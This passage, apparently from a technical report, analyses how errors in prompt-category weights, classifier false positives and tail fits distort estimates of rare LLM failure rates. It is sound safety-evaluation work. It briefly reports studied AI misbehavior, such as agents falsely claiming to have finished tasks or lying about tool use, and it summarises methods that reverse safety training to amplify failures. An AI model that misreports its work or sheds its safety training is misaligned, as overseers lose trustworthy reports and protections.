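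Low sensitivity distorts the estimated weight of a rare category less than false positives do. A classifier that misses half of the category and makes no false positives gives half the true weight, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% can inflate the weight by an arbitrarily large factor if the category is rare enough.

Survey researchers face the same problem. *The perils of cherry picking* (Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, 2015) criticizes an estimate of how many non-citizens vote in US elections. In its example, a survey has 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens, and 0.1% of the citizens mistakenly report being non-citizens, which adds about 19 people to the non-citizen group. If 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of the 519 apparent non-citizens will have voted, even if no real non-citizen did. That is 2.5% of the group, although the paper prints 2.8%.

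The survey used for the disputed estimate had questioned the same people in 2010 and 2012. Ansolabehere and colleagues found 20 respondents who said they were citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012. Voter records showed that three of them had voted in 2010. The records showed no votes that year by the 85 respondents who said they were non-citizens both times. The researchers who made the original estimate have defended it, but the worked example is valid whoever is right about the elections.

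In that example, the error mainly changes the apparent behavior of the non-citizen group and barely changes its size, which is 2.5% of the sample. The same error rate distorts both the size and the apparent behavior of a prompt category with a weight of 0.01%.

### Correcting for false positives

An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can solve the formula for the true weight:

w = (apparent weight − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

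Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the same relationship between true and apparent rates. With the correct error rates, the estimator recovers the weight of 0.01% in Example A. The next table shows the effect of getting the false-positive rate slightly wrong.

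| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected weight | Estimated failures per billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.021% | about 212 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.010% | about 101 |
| 0.105% | 0.0044% | about 45 |
| 0.11% | −0.0011% | impossible |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles the weight or makes it negative. A negative weight means the classifier flagged fewer prompts than the assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the estimator often gives negative values in disease surveys. They also object to treating a test's accuracy as known with certainty.

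To estimate the false-positive rate, the evaluator must run the classifier on prompts that people have confirmed to be ordinary. In Example A, estimating the weight to within 10% requires a false-positive rate accurate to about 0.0009 percentage points, which takes about 12 million confirmed prompts. Reading a million random prompts and counting the rare ones would be just as precise. In general, the correction needs about f/(wJ²) times as many human labels as direct counting, where f is the false-positive rate and J is the sensitivity minus f. When f is much larger than w, the correction saves work only if the evaluator can reuse the measured error rates many times.

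Medical validation studies are often far smaller. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in a health survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

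An early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis in which the test's false-positive rate was probably between 0.2% and 1.2%. The same reanalysis estimated that between 0 and 2.1% of residents had been infected.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that grade other models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable when J is low, because the formula divides by J. It can also mislead when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for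 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On these questions, one comparison that reused error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence.

A high J doesn't guarantee a reliable correction for rare prompt categories. The classifier in Example A has a J of 0.899, but its correction is fragile because the false-positive rate is ten times the category's weight. Reusing old error rates is also risky. If a change in ordinary traffic raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12% and the evaluator keeps using the old rate, the corrected weight rises from 0.01% to 0.032%, even though the rare category hasn't changed.

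### When misclassification cancels out

A wrong weight doesn't always lead to a wrong failure rate. Suppose the evaluator groups prompts by the classifier's labels, mistakes included, and measures each group's failure rate on that same traffic. The weighted average is still exact, because every prompt is counted once, as either flagged or unflagged. The next table shows this for a billion prompts in Example A.

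| | Flagged prompts | Unflagged prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 1.09 million | 998.91 million | 1 billion |
| From the rare category | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected failures | 90 | about 11 | about 101 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 9.9 million |

The flagged group is 11 times as large as the true category, but the false positives lower its failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12,000. The prompts that the classifier missed raise the failure rate of the unflagged group, so the total is still correct.

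The error does not cancel if the evaluator multiplies the classifier's weight by a failure rate from a purpose-built test set. That set contains only genuine rare-category prompts, so its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this rate by an apparent weight of 0.109% gives about 1,090 failures per billion. With ordinary failures added, the estimate is 10.8 times too high, as the finite-error formula predicts. The mistake is easy to make because it combines two natural methods, using a purpose-built test set to measure a rare category's failure rate and a classifier to measure its weight.

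Measuring a category's weight and failure rate on the same traffic takes more tests, because the evaluator would need 1.2 million flagged prompts, instead of 100,000 genuine ones, to see about 100 failures. The failure rate among unflagged prompts, 1 in 91 million, is too low to measure by ordinary testing. If the evaluator assumes that these prompts fail only once in a billion responses, the estimate falls from 101 failures to 91. If the classifier's sensitivity were 50%, an estimate based on the same assumption would leave out about half of the failures.

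### Users, messages and definitions

The weight also depends on what the evaluator counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of mental distress when using ChatGPT, both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
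|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The user shares are higher than the message shares because a single message can be enough for a person to be counted, no matter how many other messages they send. If both figures for psychosis or mania cover the same week, the average affected user sends about one message showing these signs for every seven messages the average user sends in total.

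The weight has to use the same unit as the failure rate. The aggregate rate is the chance of failure per response, so the share of messages is the closer match. Using the share of users instead would overstate these groups' contributions by a factor of three to seven. A developer who wants to know how many people might receive a harmful response needs the share of users and the chance of at least one failure per user.

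The definitions also differ within a row. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well, so the ratio of 3 reflects a change of both definition and unit. The three groups overlap because some messages show more than one kind of distress. An evaluator would have to sort these messages into non-overlapping categories before using the shares as weights.

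OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that "even small differences in how we measure them can have a significant impact". It says they may change materially as its methods improve and its users' behavior changes. It also accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Because of rounding alone, a share reported as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% if it was rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent.

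Combining these shares with failure counts from a different study can give impossible results. Williams and colleagues found that 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI had earlier estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 of every 100,000, showed heightened attachment. Dividing the first number by the second gives a failure rate of 107%.

For mental health, the same calculation gives 52%, although OpenAI's automated graders had found failures in only 8% of an earlier model's responses to deliberately difficult conversations. For self-harm, it gives about 7%, which looks reasonable but is no more trustworthy. The two publications cover different models and periods and probably use different definitions, and Williams and colleagues studied only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

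### Using old traffic to predict new traffic

Even a perfectly measured weight describes past traffic. Deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations from an earlier deployment, gives some evidence of how much this matters. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for three of the models and compared them with the actual rates after release. The same automated graders judged the simulated and real responses.

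OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. The lowest rate it treats as measurable is 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from three of the four deployments were about 200,000 messages each, and a sample of that size would contain one case of such a rare behavior on average, but none 37% of the time.

Much of this accuracy may come from some rates changing little between models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those.

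For GPT-5.4, the change in prompts alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, which is evidence that ordinary changes in the prompt mix don't usually cause enormous errors.

These tests measure the effect of changes in the prompt mix as a whole, so they do not show how large the error in any single weight could be. Suppose a category supplies 1% of the cases of some misbehavior, and all the other contributions are correct. Overstating the category's weight by a factor of about 150 would overstate the total by a factor of only 2.5. Omitting the category would lower the total by 1%. Errors in several weights can also offset one another.

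The misbehavior in these tests is also far more common than the catastrophic failures in Example A. The rarest kind the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4 occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 responses, compared with about 0.01 times per 100,000 for the failures in the example.

Traffic can also change within a single deployment. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically changed more within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed its system prompts and other settings during these periods, so shifting traffic may not be the only cause.

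The ChatGPT usage data also exclude business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If half of all prompts are missing from a dataset, and the rare category has a weight of 0.1% in the missing half and 0.01% in the other, its true weight is 0.055%. The available data would understate it by a factor of 5.5, however many prompts the evaluator counted.

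### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the AI companies usually can't see private traffic, so they may have to estimate weights from public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, whose users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make their conversations public. They had three newer models write the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic.

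Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the comparison to five models. They report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. Their average errors for misaligned behavior, such as lying about tool use, are larger than those in the earlier paper.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
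|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error when it does not | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll say their numbers may differ from the paper's because they added models. They also found that the "raw" errors were about 37 times larger in six categories of misbehavior than in the others. They associate these six categories, which include falsely claiming to have finished a task, with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools.

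That figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6. That average covers only eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including these six, so if forecasts for all six were typically wrong by a factor of 37 or more, it would be at least about 28. Smoothing probably explains the difference. If a behavior occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses in private traffic but never in 100,000 WildChat conversations, the raw ratio is infinite, while adding half a case to the WildChat count reduces it to about 40. A few very small counts can therefore dominate an average of raw errors.

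The agent-related forecasts seem to be worse, because a second measure that allows for sampling noise also showed significantly larger errors. Sheahan and Carroll point out that WildChat contains little of the tool use and long-running work in which these failures tend to occur. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The relevant prompt categories therefore have weights close to zero in WildChat, however common they are in current use.

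### Hidden weights in benchmarks

An evaluator who never estimates category weights may still be using them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests how often models fail when they receive the same prompt many times. The main test runs 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, 100 times each at the lowest randomness setting. Broadwater averages the failure rates over all the prompts, which weights every category equally, and multiplies the result by the number of queries in a deployment. This gives about 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N E4B and 7,821 for GPT-OSS-20B.

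Averaging over the prompts gives each of the 18 risk categories a weight of about 5.6%, including fraud, child sexual abuse, and weapon use and development. Ordinary requests get no weight. If a category's true weight were 0.01%, the benchmark's weight would be about 560 times too large. If only 0.1% of queries resembled the benchmark and the rest were harmless, the expected failures would fall to about 20 per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 8 for GPT-OSS.

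The weights also depend on how the benchmark's designers divided the subject into categories. Each category has five prompts, so security risks, which are split into three categories, make up a sixth of the prompts, while child harm, which has one, makes up an eighteenth. Splitting child harm into three categories of five prompts each would nearly triple its weight without any change in what users ask.

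Changing the weights can also change which model looks safer. Suppose one model fails on 30% of the prompts in one category and 5% in another, while a second model fails on 10% and 15%. With equal weights, their failure rates are 17.5% and 12.5%, so the second model looks safer. If the first category makes up 10% of traffic and the second 90%, the rates are 7.5% and 14.5%, and the first model looks safer.

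The gap between models also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater's main estimate counts harmful answers, responses that do not clearly refuse a harmful request, and gibberish. By this definition, Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. Leaving out gibberish raises the ratio to 11.4, and counting only harmful answers gives 4.25. Broadwater says that the failure probabilities apply only to the tested mix of prompts and conditions, and that multiplying them by traffic is a first-order approximation.

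Williams and colleagues compare real traffic with a test set of prompts that had previously caused trouble. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of the relevant test prompts and in 0.11% of production responses, a ratio of about 60. For harassment, the figures were 21% and 0.063%, a ratio of about 330. No single factor would therefore convert test rates into production rates for both categories. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed help with non-violent wrongdoing in response to 0.0% of the relevant test prompts, but in about 11 of every 100,000 production responses.

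## Combining weight errors with tail errors and reporting a range

An evaluator who has settled on a weight for the rare category still has to estimate how dangerous its prompts are. For some forecasts, uncertainty about how quickly the tail falls off is so large that a twofold error in the weight hardly matters, but this depends on the threshold and on how much testing the evaluator has done.

### A wrong slope against a wrong weight

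In Example B, the rare category holds 0.01% of traffic, and the share of its prompts above an elicitation score ψ is e^(−2(ψ + 3)). If an evaluator estimates the slope as 1.5 instead of 2, the estimated share is too high by a factor of e^(0.5(ψ + 3)). An elicitation probability of one half has a score of 0.37, so the estimated frequency of prompts above that score is about 5.4 times too high, whereas doubling the category's weight would only double the estimated frequency.

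A wrong weight changes the category's frequency by the same factor at every threshold, while the effect of a wrong slope grows with the score. If the slope is too small by Δ and the weight is too large by a factor of k, the two errors have the same effect when e^(Δ(ψ + 3)) = k, or

ψ = −3 + (log k)/Δ

For a doubled weight and a slope of 1.5, this gives a score of −1.61, or an elicitation probability of 0.0066. At thresholds below that probability, the doubled weight causes the larger error, and at higher thresholds the wrong slope does. For a weight ten times too large, that probability rises to 0.82, so the weight error is larger for most thresholds an evaluator would choose.

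The next table compares these errors for a deployment of 100 million prompts.

| Forecast in Example B | Correct inputs | Slope read as 1.5 | Weight doubled | Weight ten times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that elicit the behavior more than half the time | 12 | 64 | 24 | 119 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Expected failures | 202 | 300 | 251 | 648 |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows where the tail starts and is wrong only about its slope. A line fitted to high scores passes close to them, so a slope error grows over a shorter distance. If the evaluator fits the line from a known score that one in ten of the category's prompts exceeds, a slope of 1.5 inflates the estimated frequency of scores above one half by a factor of 3.0. The threshold at which this error has the same effect as doubling the weight rises to about 0.20.

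A slope error of this size is easy to make with few data points. A slope estimated from ten scores, the number Jones and colleagues used, has a typical error of about 30%. With a thousand prompts from the category and an exponential tail, the error falls to about 3%, which changes the estimated frequency above one half by about 21%. To know the weight equally well, an evaluator would have to find about 22 rare prompts in random traffic, which means reading about 220,000 prompts. So the slope is the bigger problem when an evaluator has barely tested the category, but the weight becomes the bigger problem after thorough testing if they have read only 10,000 prompts of traffic.

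The two errors also multiply. An evaluator who reads the slope as 1.5 and doubles the weight will overstate the frequency above one half by a factor of 10.8.

### When the data contain no tail

A fitted slope extends the tail beyond the data, whereas an evaluator who only reuses the observed outcomes treats anything larger than the largest of them as impossible. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study how this affects the total of many independent quantities, such as financial losses. They cut off the top of each quantity's distribution and calculate how much the probability of a very large total changes.

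With light tails, a very large total usually comes from many quantities being somewhat above average, so cutting off the far tail hardly affects it. With power-law tails, as in the single-loss approximation, the usual cause is one enormous value, which the cutoff can rule out. Huang and colleagues prove that if the cutoff is too low, the estimate misses almost all of the true probability. When the total exceeds its average by a fixed amount per quantity, they show that the estimate is reliable if the cutoff grows faster than n, the number of quantities. For common light-tailed distributions, a cutoff that grows like log n is enough.

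They convert these results into sample sizes, using an argument they describe as intuitive and not fully rigorous. For a total of 100 quantities and a target probability of 1 in 10 million, their formulas require about 1,400 observations if the quantities are exponentially distributed and over a billion if they follow a power law. Their simulations show a similar gap. With 10,000 observations, about half of the light-tailed estimates were within roughly 50% of the true value. Even with 100 million observations, more than three-quarters of the estimates for the two heaviest power laws missed nearly all of the probability.

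Huang and colleagues found that the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the same data, vastly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails, even when the sample size approached the inverse of the target probability. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat but could add bias. Estimating the tail index did identify the cases where an evaluator should collect more data.

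The total damage from many AI failures is a sum of this kind. If damage has a power-law tail and the evaluator has seen only small incidents, the estimated chance of a disaster may be close to zero. Doubling the rare category's weight would only double that estimate, so in this case missing the tail causes a much larger error than getting the weight wrong. But leaving out the rare category can also cause the evaluator to miss the tail, as in random samples of 10,000 prompts from Example B.

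### Adding independent errors

The rare category contributes wpⱼ to the aggregate rate. Let a be the relative error in the estimated weight and b the relative error in the estimated failure rate, both as standard deviations. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the relative variance of the product is

(1 + a²)(1 + b²) − 1 = a² + b² + a²b²

When both errors are small, the last term is negligible and the combined error is about √(a² + b²).

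Suppose the evaluator in Example A finds 10 rare prompts in 100,000 and sees 100 failures in 100,000 tests of the category. The weight has an error of 32% and the failure rate has an error of 10%, which combine to 33%. Running four times as many tests would halve the error in the failure rate but lower the combined error only to 32%.

This approximation becomes inaccurate when the errors are large. With one rare prompt and one failure, the weight and the failure rate each have an error of 100%. The approximation gives an error of 141% for their product, while the full formula gives 173%, and a symmetric interval around the estimate would include negative failure rates. Treating such errors as factors and working with logarithms is better, because the variances of the logarithms add exactly for independent errors of any size. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 for the weight and a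 factor of 3 for the failure rate, it is a factor of about 13 for their product.

The formula also fails when the errors are correlated, because a correlation of ρ adds a term of about 2ρab. The correlation is negative if the evaluator measures the failure rate on the prompts that a classifier flagged, because false positives raise the apparent weight and lower the apparent failure rate. It could be positive if the evaluator guesses both numbers from the same alarming reports. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when several parts of a risk model depend on one uncertain number. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells analysts in Regulatory Guide 1.174 to correlate the sampled values for all such parts. If analysts drew the values independently, errors that occur together in reality could cancel out.

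If the tests produce no failures, b is undefined, and the evaluator has to use an upper limit on the failure rate instead.

### The mean weight and the median weight

The aggregate rate is linear in the weight. If the uncertainty about the weight is independent of the uncertainty about the failure rates, its expected value is therefore

E[p] = E[w] × E[pⱼ] + (1 − E[w]) × E[pᵣₑₛₜ]

The expected number of failures depends on the weight only through its mean, so two evaluators with the same mean weight will expect the same number of failures even if their ranges of uncertainty are very different.

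But the mean can be far from the weight that seems most plausible. Suppose the evaluator's uncertainty about the weight is log-normal, meaning the weight's logarithm has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean is then e^(σ²/2) times the median.

| Factor for one standard deviation | Mean weight divided by median |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 14 |

If the median weight in Example A is 0.01% and one standard deviation is a factor of 10, the mean weight is about 0.14%. The rare category should produce about 1,400 failures per billion prompts. An evaluator who uses the median weight will report 100, which understates the expected failures by a factor of 14.

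About half of this mean comes from weights above 2%, although the weight has only a 1% chance of being that large. About 4.5% of the mean comes from impossible weights above 100%, but capping those at 100% barely changes the result. The expected number of failures depends heavily on how much probability the evaluator gives to weights hundreds of times larger than the median. A small sample of traffic may be a better guide to that probability than a careful choice of distribution. If the evaluator reads 10,000 prompts and finds one from the category, a weight above 2% is practically impossible.

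The chance of at least one failure is not linear in the weight, so calculating it from the mean weight gives the wrong answer. Over 10 million prompts, the chance is 64% at the median weight and practically 100% at the mean weight. Averaged over the whole log-normal distribution, it is about 58%, because the many plausible weights below the median leave a good chance of no failure.

The evaluator can add up the expected contributions of several categories. The NRC says that adding across different hazards is mathematically correct because the hazards are independent, but expected values add even when the estimates are correlated. The NRC also warns that analysts often treat the less important hazards more conservatively, which can distort comparisons between them. An evaluator would distort risk shares in the same way by using a best estimate for one prompt category and an upper limit for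 another.

### Reporting a range

The simplest way to show the uncertainty is to calculate the estimate at both ends of the interval for the weight. With 10 rare prompts in 100,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.0048% to 0.018%, which gives about 50 to 180 failures per billion in Example A. Since the aggregate rate rises steadily with the weight of a dangerous category, every weight in the interval gives a result within this range. Behavior frequency and worst-query risk also rise with the weight, so the same method works for them.

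If the failure rate is also uncertain, the evaluator could combine the low ends of the two ranges, then the high ends. With 100 observed failures, that widens the range to about 40 to 225. This is more cautious than a 95% interval because both errors would have to be large in the same direction to reach either end. Combining the errors on a logarithmic scale gives a narrower range of about 48 to 190.

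A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe can turn the calculation around and ask how large the weight could be before the claim becomes false. If the aggregate rate must not exceed a limit T, then

w ≤ (T − pᵣₑₛₜ)/(pⱼ − pᵣₑₛₜ)

In Example A, a limit of 1 in 100 million requires a weight below about 0.0009%, but the true weight is 11 times that. In a deployment where the weight was below 0.0009%, an evaluator could support that claim at 95% confidence by reading about 330,000 random prompts and finding none from the category.

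This form makes the requirement easy to check and shows when no weight for the rare category would be small enough. For example, 900,000 ordinary prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate hundreds of times the limit. Without other evidence about ordinary prompts, the claim therefore fails even if the rare category has a weight of zero.

The largest acceptable weight also depends on the tail. Suppose the developer in Example B claims that at most one prompt in 100 million elicits the behavior more than half the time. For the claim to hold, the category's weight must be below about 0.0008% if the slope is 2, or below about 0.00016% if the slope is 1.5. A developer who is unsure of the slope can report both limits.

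The closer the estimate is to the limit, the more precisely the evaluator must know the weight. The NRC takes this approach with proposed changes to nuclear plants. It treats an increase in core damage frequency as very small if it is below one in a million per reactor per year, and it describes the lines between its regions as intentionally blurry. A simple bounding calculation can be enough when a result is far below the guideline, but results close to it need more detailed analysis.

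### Worst cases over nearby mixes

An interval for the weight describes the traffic that the evaluator sampled. To allow for later changes in traffic, a developer could consider every mix of prompts within a set distance of the measured one and report the worst result. This approach is called distributionally robust optimization, and one common distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose the rare category's weight changes from w to w′ and the other weights adjust in proportion. The divergence of the new mix from the old one is

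w′ log(w′/w) + (1 − w′) log((1 − w′)/(1 − w))

If w′ = kw and both weights are small, the divergence is about w(k log k − k + 1). For a given k, it is proportional to the original weight w. Raising a weight from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a thousandfold increase, produces a divergence of only 0.006. Shifting two categories from half of traffic each to about 55% and 45% would produce the same divergence.

The divergence is so small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old weights over all prompts in the new mix. Only one prompt in a thousand belongs to the category, so even a ratio of 1,000 adds little to the average. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, note more generally that this divergence controls only the mean of the log-likelihood ratio. Bounds for rare events need control of all its moments,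 so the paper uses Rényi divergences, a family of distances that can provide that control.

The next table shows the worst case for Example A when the divergence is at most 0.01, which is about the divergence between a 50/50 split and a 57/43 split.

| Measured weight | Largest weight allowed | Increase | Failures per billion at the measured weight | Failures per billion in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
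| 0.01% | 0.38% | 38-fold | 101 | about 3,800 |
| 0.0001% | 0.16% | 1,600-fold | 2 | about 1,600 |
| 0.000001% | 0.096% | 96,000-fold | 1 | about 960 |

The measured weight falls by a factor of 10,000 from the first row to the last, but the worst case falls only by a factor of four. This follows the pattern of the formula for worst-case tail probabilities in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021). Under the Kullback–Leibler limit, the worst-case probability shrinks only logarithmically as the baseline probability goes to zero, so carefully showing that a category is extremely rare does very little to lower a developer's worst-case estimate.

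If damage has no upper limit, the worst case can be infinite and therefore useless. *What's in a ball?* (2015) shows that this happens even under a small Kullback–Leibler limit if the baseline has a sufficiently heavy tail, because the limit then allows distributions with no finite mean. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves that any positive limit on the usual divergences allows some alternatives with heavier tails than the baseline.

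For prompt categories, limiting the factor by which any weight can change is more informative. If no weight can rise more than fivefold, neither can the aggregate rate. Birrell and colleagues consider such a limit too restrictive for many continuous models, because it forces the tail of every alternative distribution to fall at least as fast as the baseline's. With a fixed list of categories, the developer can choose the factor based on past changes in traffic and allow a larger one for categories that a new capability might make popular.

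Neither limit helps with a category whose measured weight is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, and the divergence is infinite if the new mix contains such a prompt. The evaluator can therefore stress-test the category only after giving it a positive weight. In nuclear safety, the NRC calls the corresponding problem "completeness uncertainty" and says that the size of a contribution nobody has analyzed is difficult, if not impossible, to determine.

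### Better estimates of the failure rate

Researchers published several methods in 2026 for measuring very small failure rates. Most of them hold the prompt fixed and look for rare responses.

Weighted ensemble sampling, by Liu and colleagues, keeps a set of partial responses, each representing a share of the model's probability. At intervals, the method groups similar responses and copies or removes some so that unusual groups receive more computation. It adjusts the shares to compensate, so the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, but the choice affects efficiency. For one prompt given to a small story-writing model, the reference probability of a toxic story was 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, while grouping only by the toxicity of the text so far needed more than twice as many. With the best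 grouping, the average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference, but single runs varied by more than the probability itself.

The method can also stay more accurate than alternatives if the developer later broadens the definition of a failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. The weighted ensemble estimates that used the model's internal representations stayed within about 3% of the reference, while two methods that had concentrated on the original failures were about 60% off at the lowest threshold.

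Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then shift them in the opposite direction until failures become common. They choose the size of this shift, called the amplification, using a scan that needs no labels. At that amplification, they label about a thousand responses and use the failures to estimate both the failure rate and how quickly its logarithm changes with amplification. They then extrapolate the logarithm along a straight line to estimate the failure rate of the unamplified model.

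Of the 41 estimates by Reichherzer and colleagues, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which were as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, on short code completions with fixed prompts. The researchers also reweighted the amplified failures to match the original model, which avoids assuming a straight line. This worked well when the amplified model made the same kinds of mistakes as the original. In one case where the mistakes differed, the estimate was nearly 80 times too low.

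In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely, then reweight the samples. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by particular tokens appearing in the output, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They acknowledge that the risk in deployment may average over many inputs, but they keep the input fixed to isolate the search for rare outputs.

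Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy), varied the input instead. They filled in templates for school math problems with different names and numbers and learned which values tended to cause errors. They then tested those values more often and corrected for the uneven sampling. This needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished between models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

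Kim and colleagues' results show why the input distribution still matters. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues chose a uniform distribution, so they know how often each value occurs. If real users asked about 2/7 twice as often, the failure rate could rise by up to 82%.

All four methods reduce uncertainty about the failure rate on specified inputs, but not about the weight of a real prompt category.

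### Splitting a budget between traffic and tests

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between labeling traffic, which improves the weight, and testing the category, which improves the failure rate. Let m be the number of random prompts labeled, at a cost of c each, and t the number of tests run on the category, at a cost of d each. The expected counts are mw rare prompts and tpⱼ failures, so for independent errors the relative variance of the category's contribution is about

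1/(mw) + 1/(tpⱼ)

At the best split, an extra dollar must reduce the variance equally in either use. A dollar buys 1/c labels, and each label reduces the first term by about 1/(m²w). Doing the same for the tests gives

1/(cm²w) = 1/(dt²pⱼ)

and therefore

spending on labels / spending on tests = cm/(dt) = √((c/w)/(d/pⱼ))

Here c/w is the average cost of finding one rare prompt in traffic, and d/pⱼ is the average cost of producing one failure in the tests. The developer should divide spending between sampling traffic and running tests in proportion to the square roots of these two costs.

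In Example A, finding a rare prompt takes 10,000 labels and producing a failure takes 1,000 tests. If labels and tests cost the same, about 76% of the budget should go to labels. With that split and a million labels and tests in total, the combined error is 13%. An even split is almost as good, at 15%, but spending 90% on tests raises the error to 32%. If each label costs 100 times as much as a test, about 97% of the budget should go to labels.

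Suppose a better estimator of the failure rate made each test in Example A as informative as 800 ordinary tests. The developer would move nearly all the budget to labels, and the error would fall from 13% to 10%. Even if the developer knew the failure rate exactly, the error would still be 10%, because a million random prompts contain only about 100 from the category.

Researchers who simulate factories and service systems have studied a similar trade-off. They collect data on inputs such as customer demand, then run simulations to choose the best design. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) divides one budget between data and simulation, and notes that more simulations cannot reduce the uncertainty caused by too little input data. According to *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection* (2025), the data are usually far more expensive than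 the simulations.

The best split depends on w and pⱼ, which the developer is trying to measure. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) handles this kind of problem by allocating the budget in batches and recalculating the split after each one. A developer could do the same, starting with a small sample of traffic and a few thousand tests.

The goal in these papers is to choose the best option, which can require less accurate weights than estimating a failure rate. If the same rare category supplies nearly all the failures of two models, the ratio of their aggregate rates is close to the ratio of their failure rates in that category, because the category's weight cancels. A developer can then tell which model is safer without knowing how many failures either will cause.

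### Sampling real traffic directly

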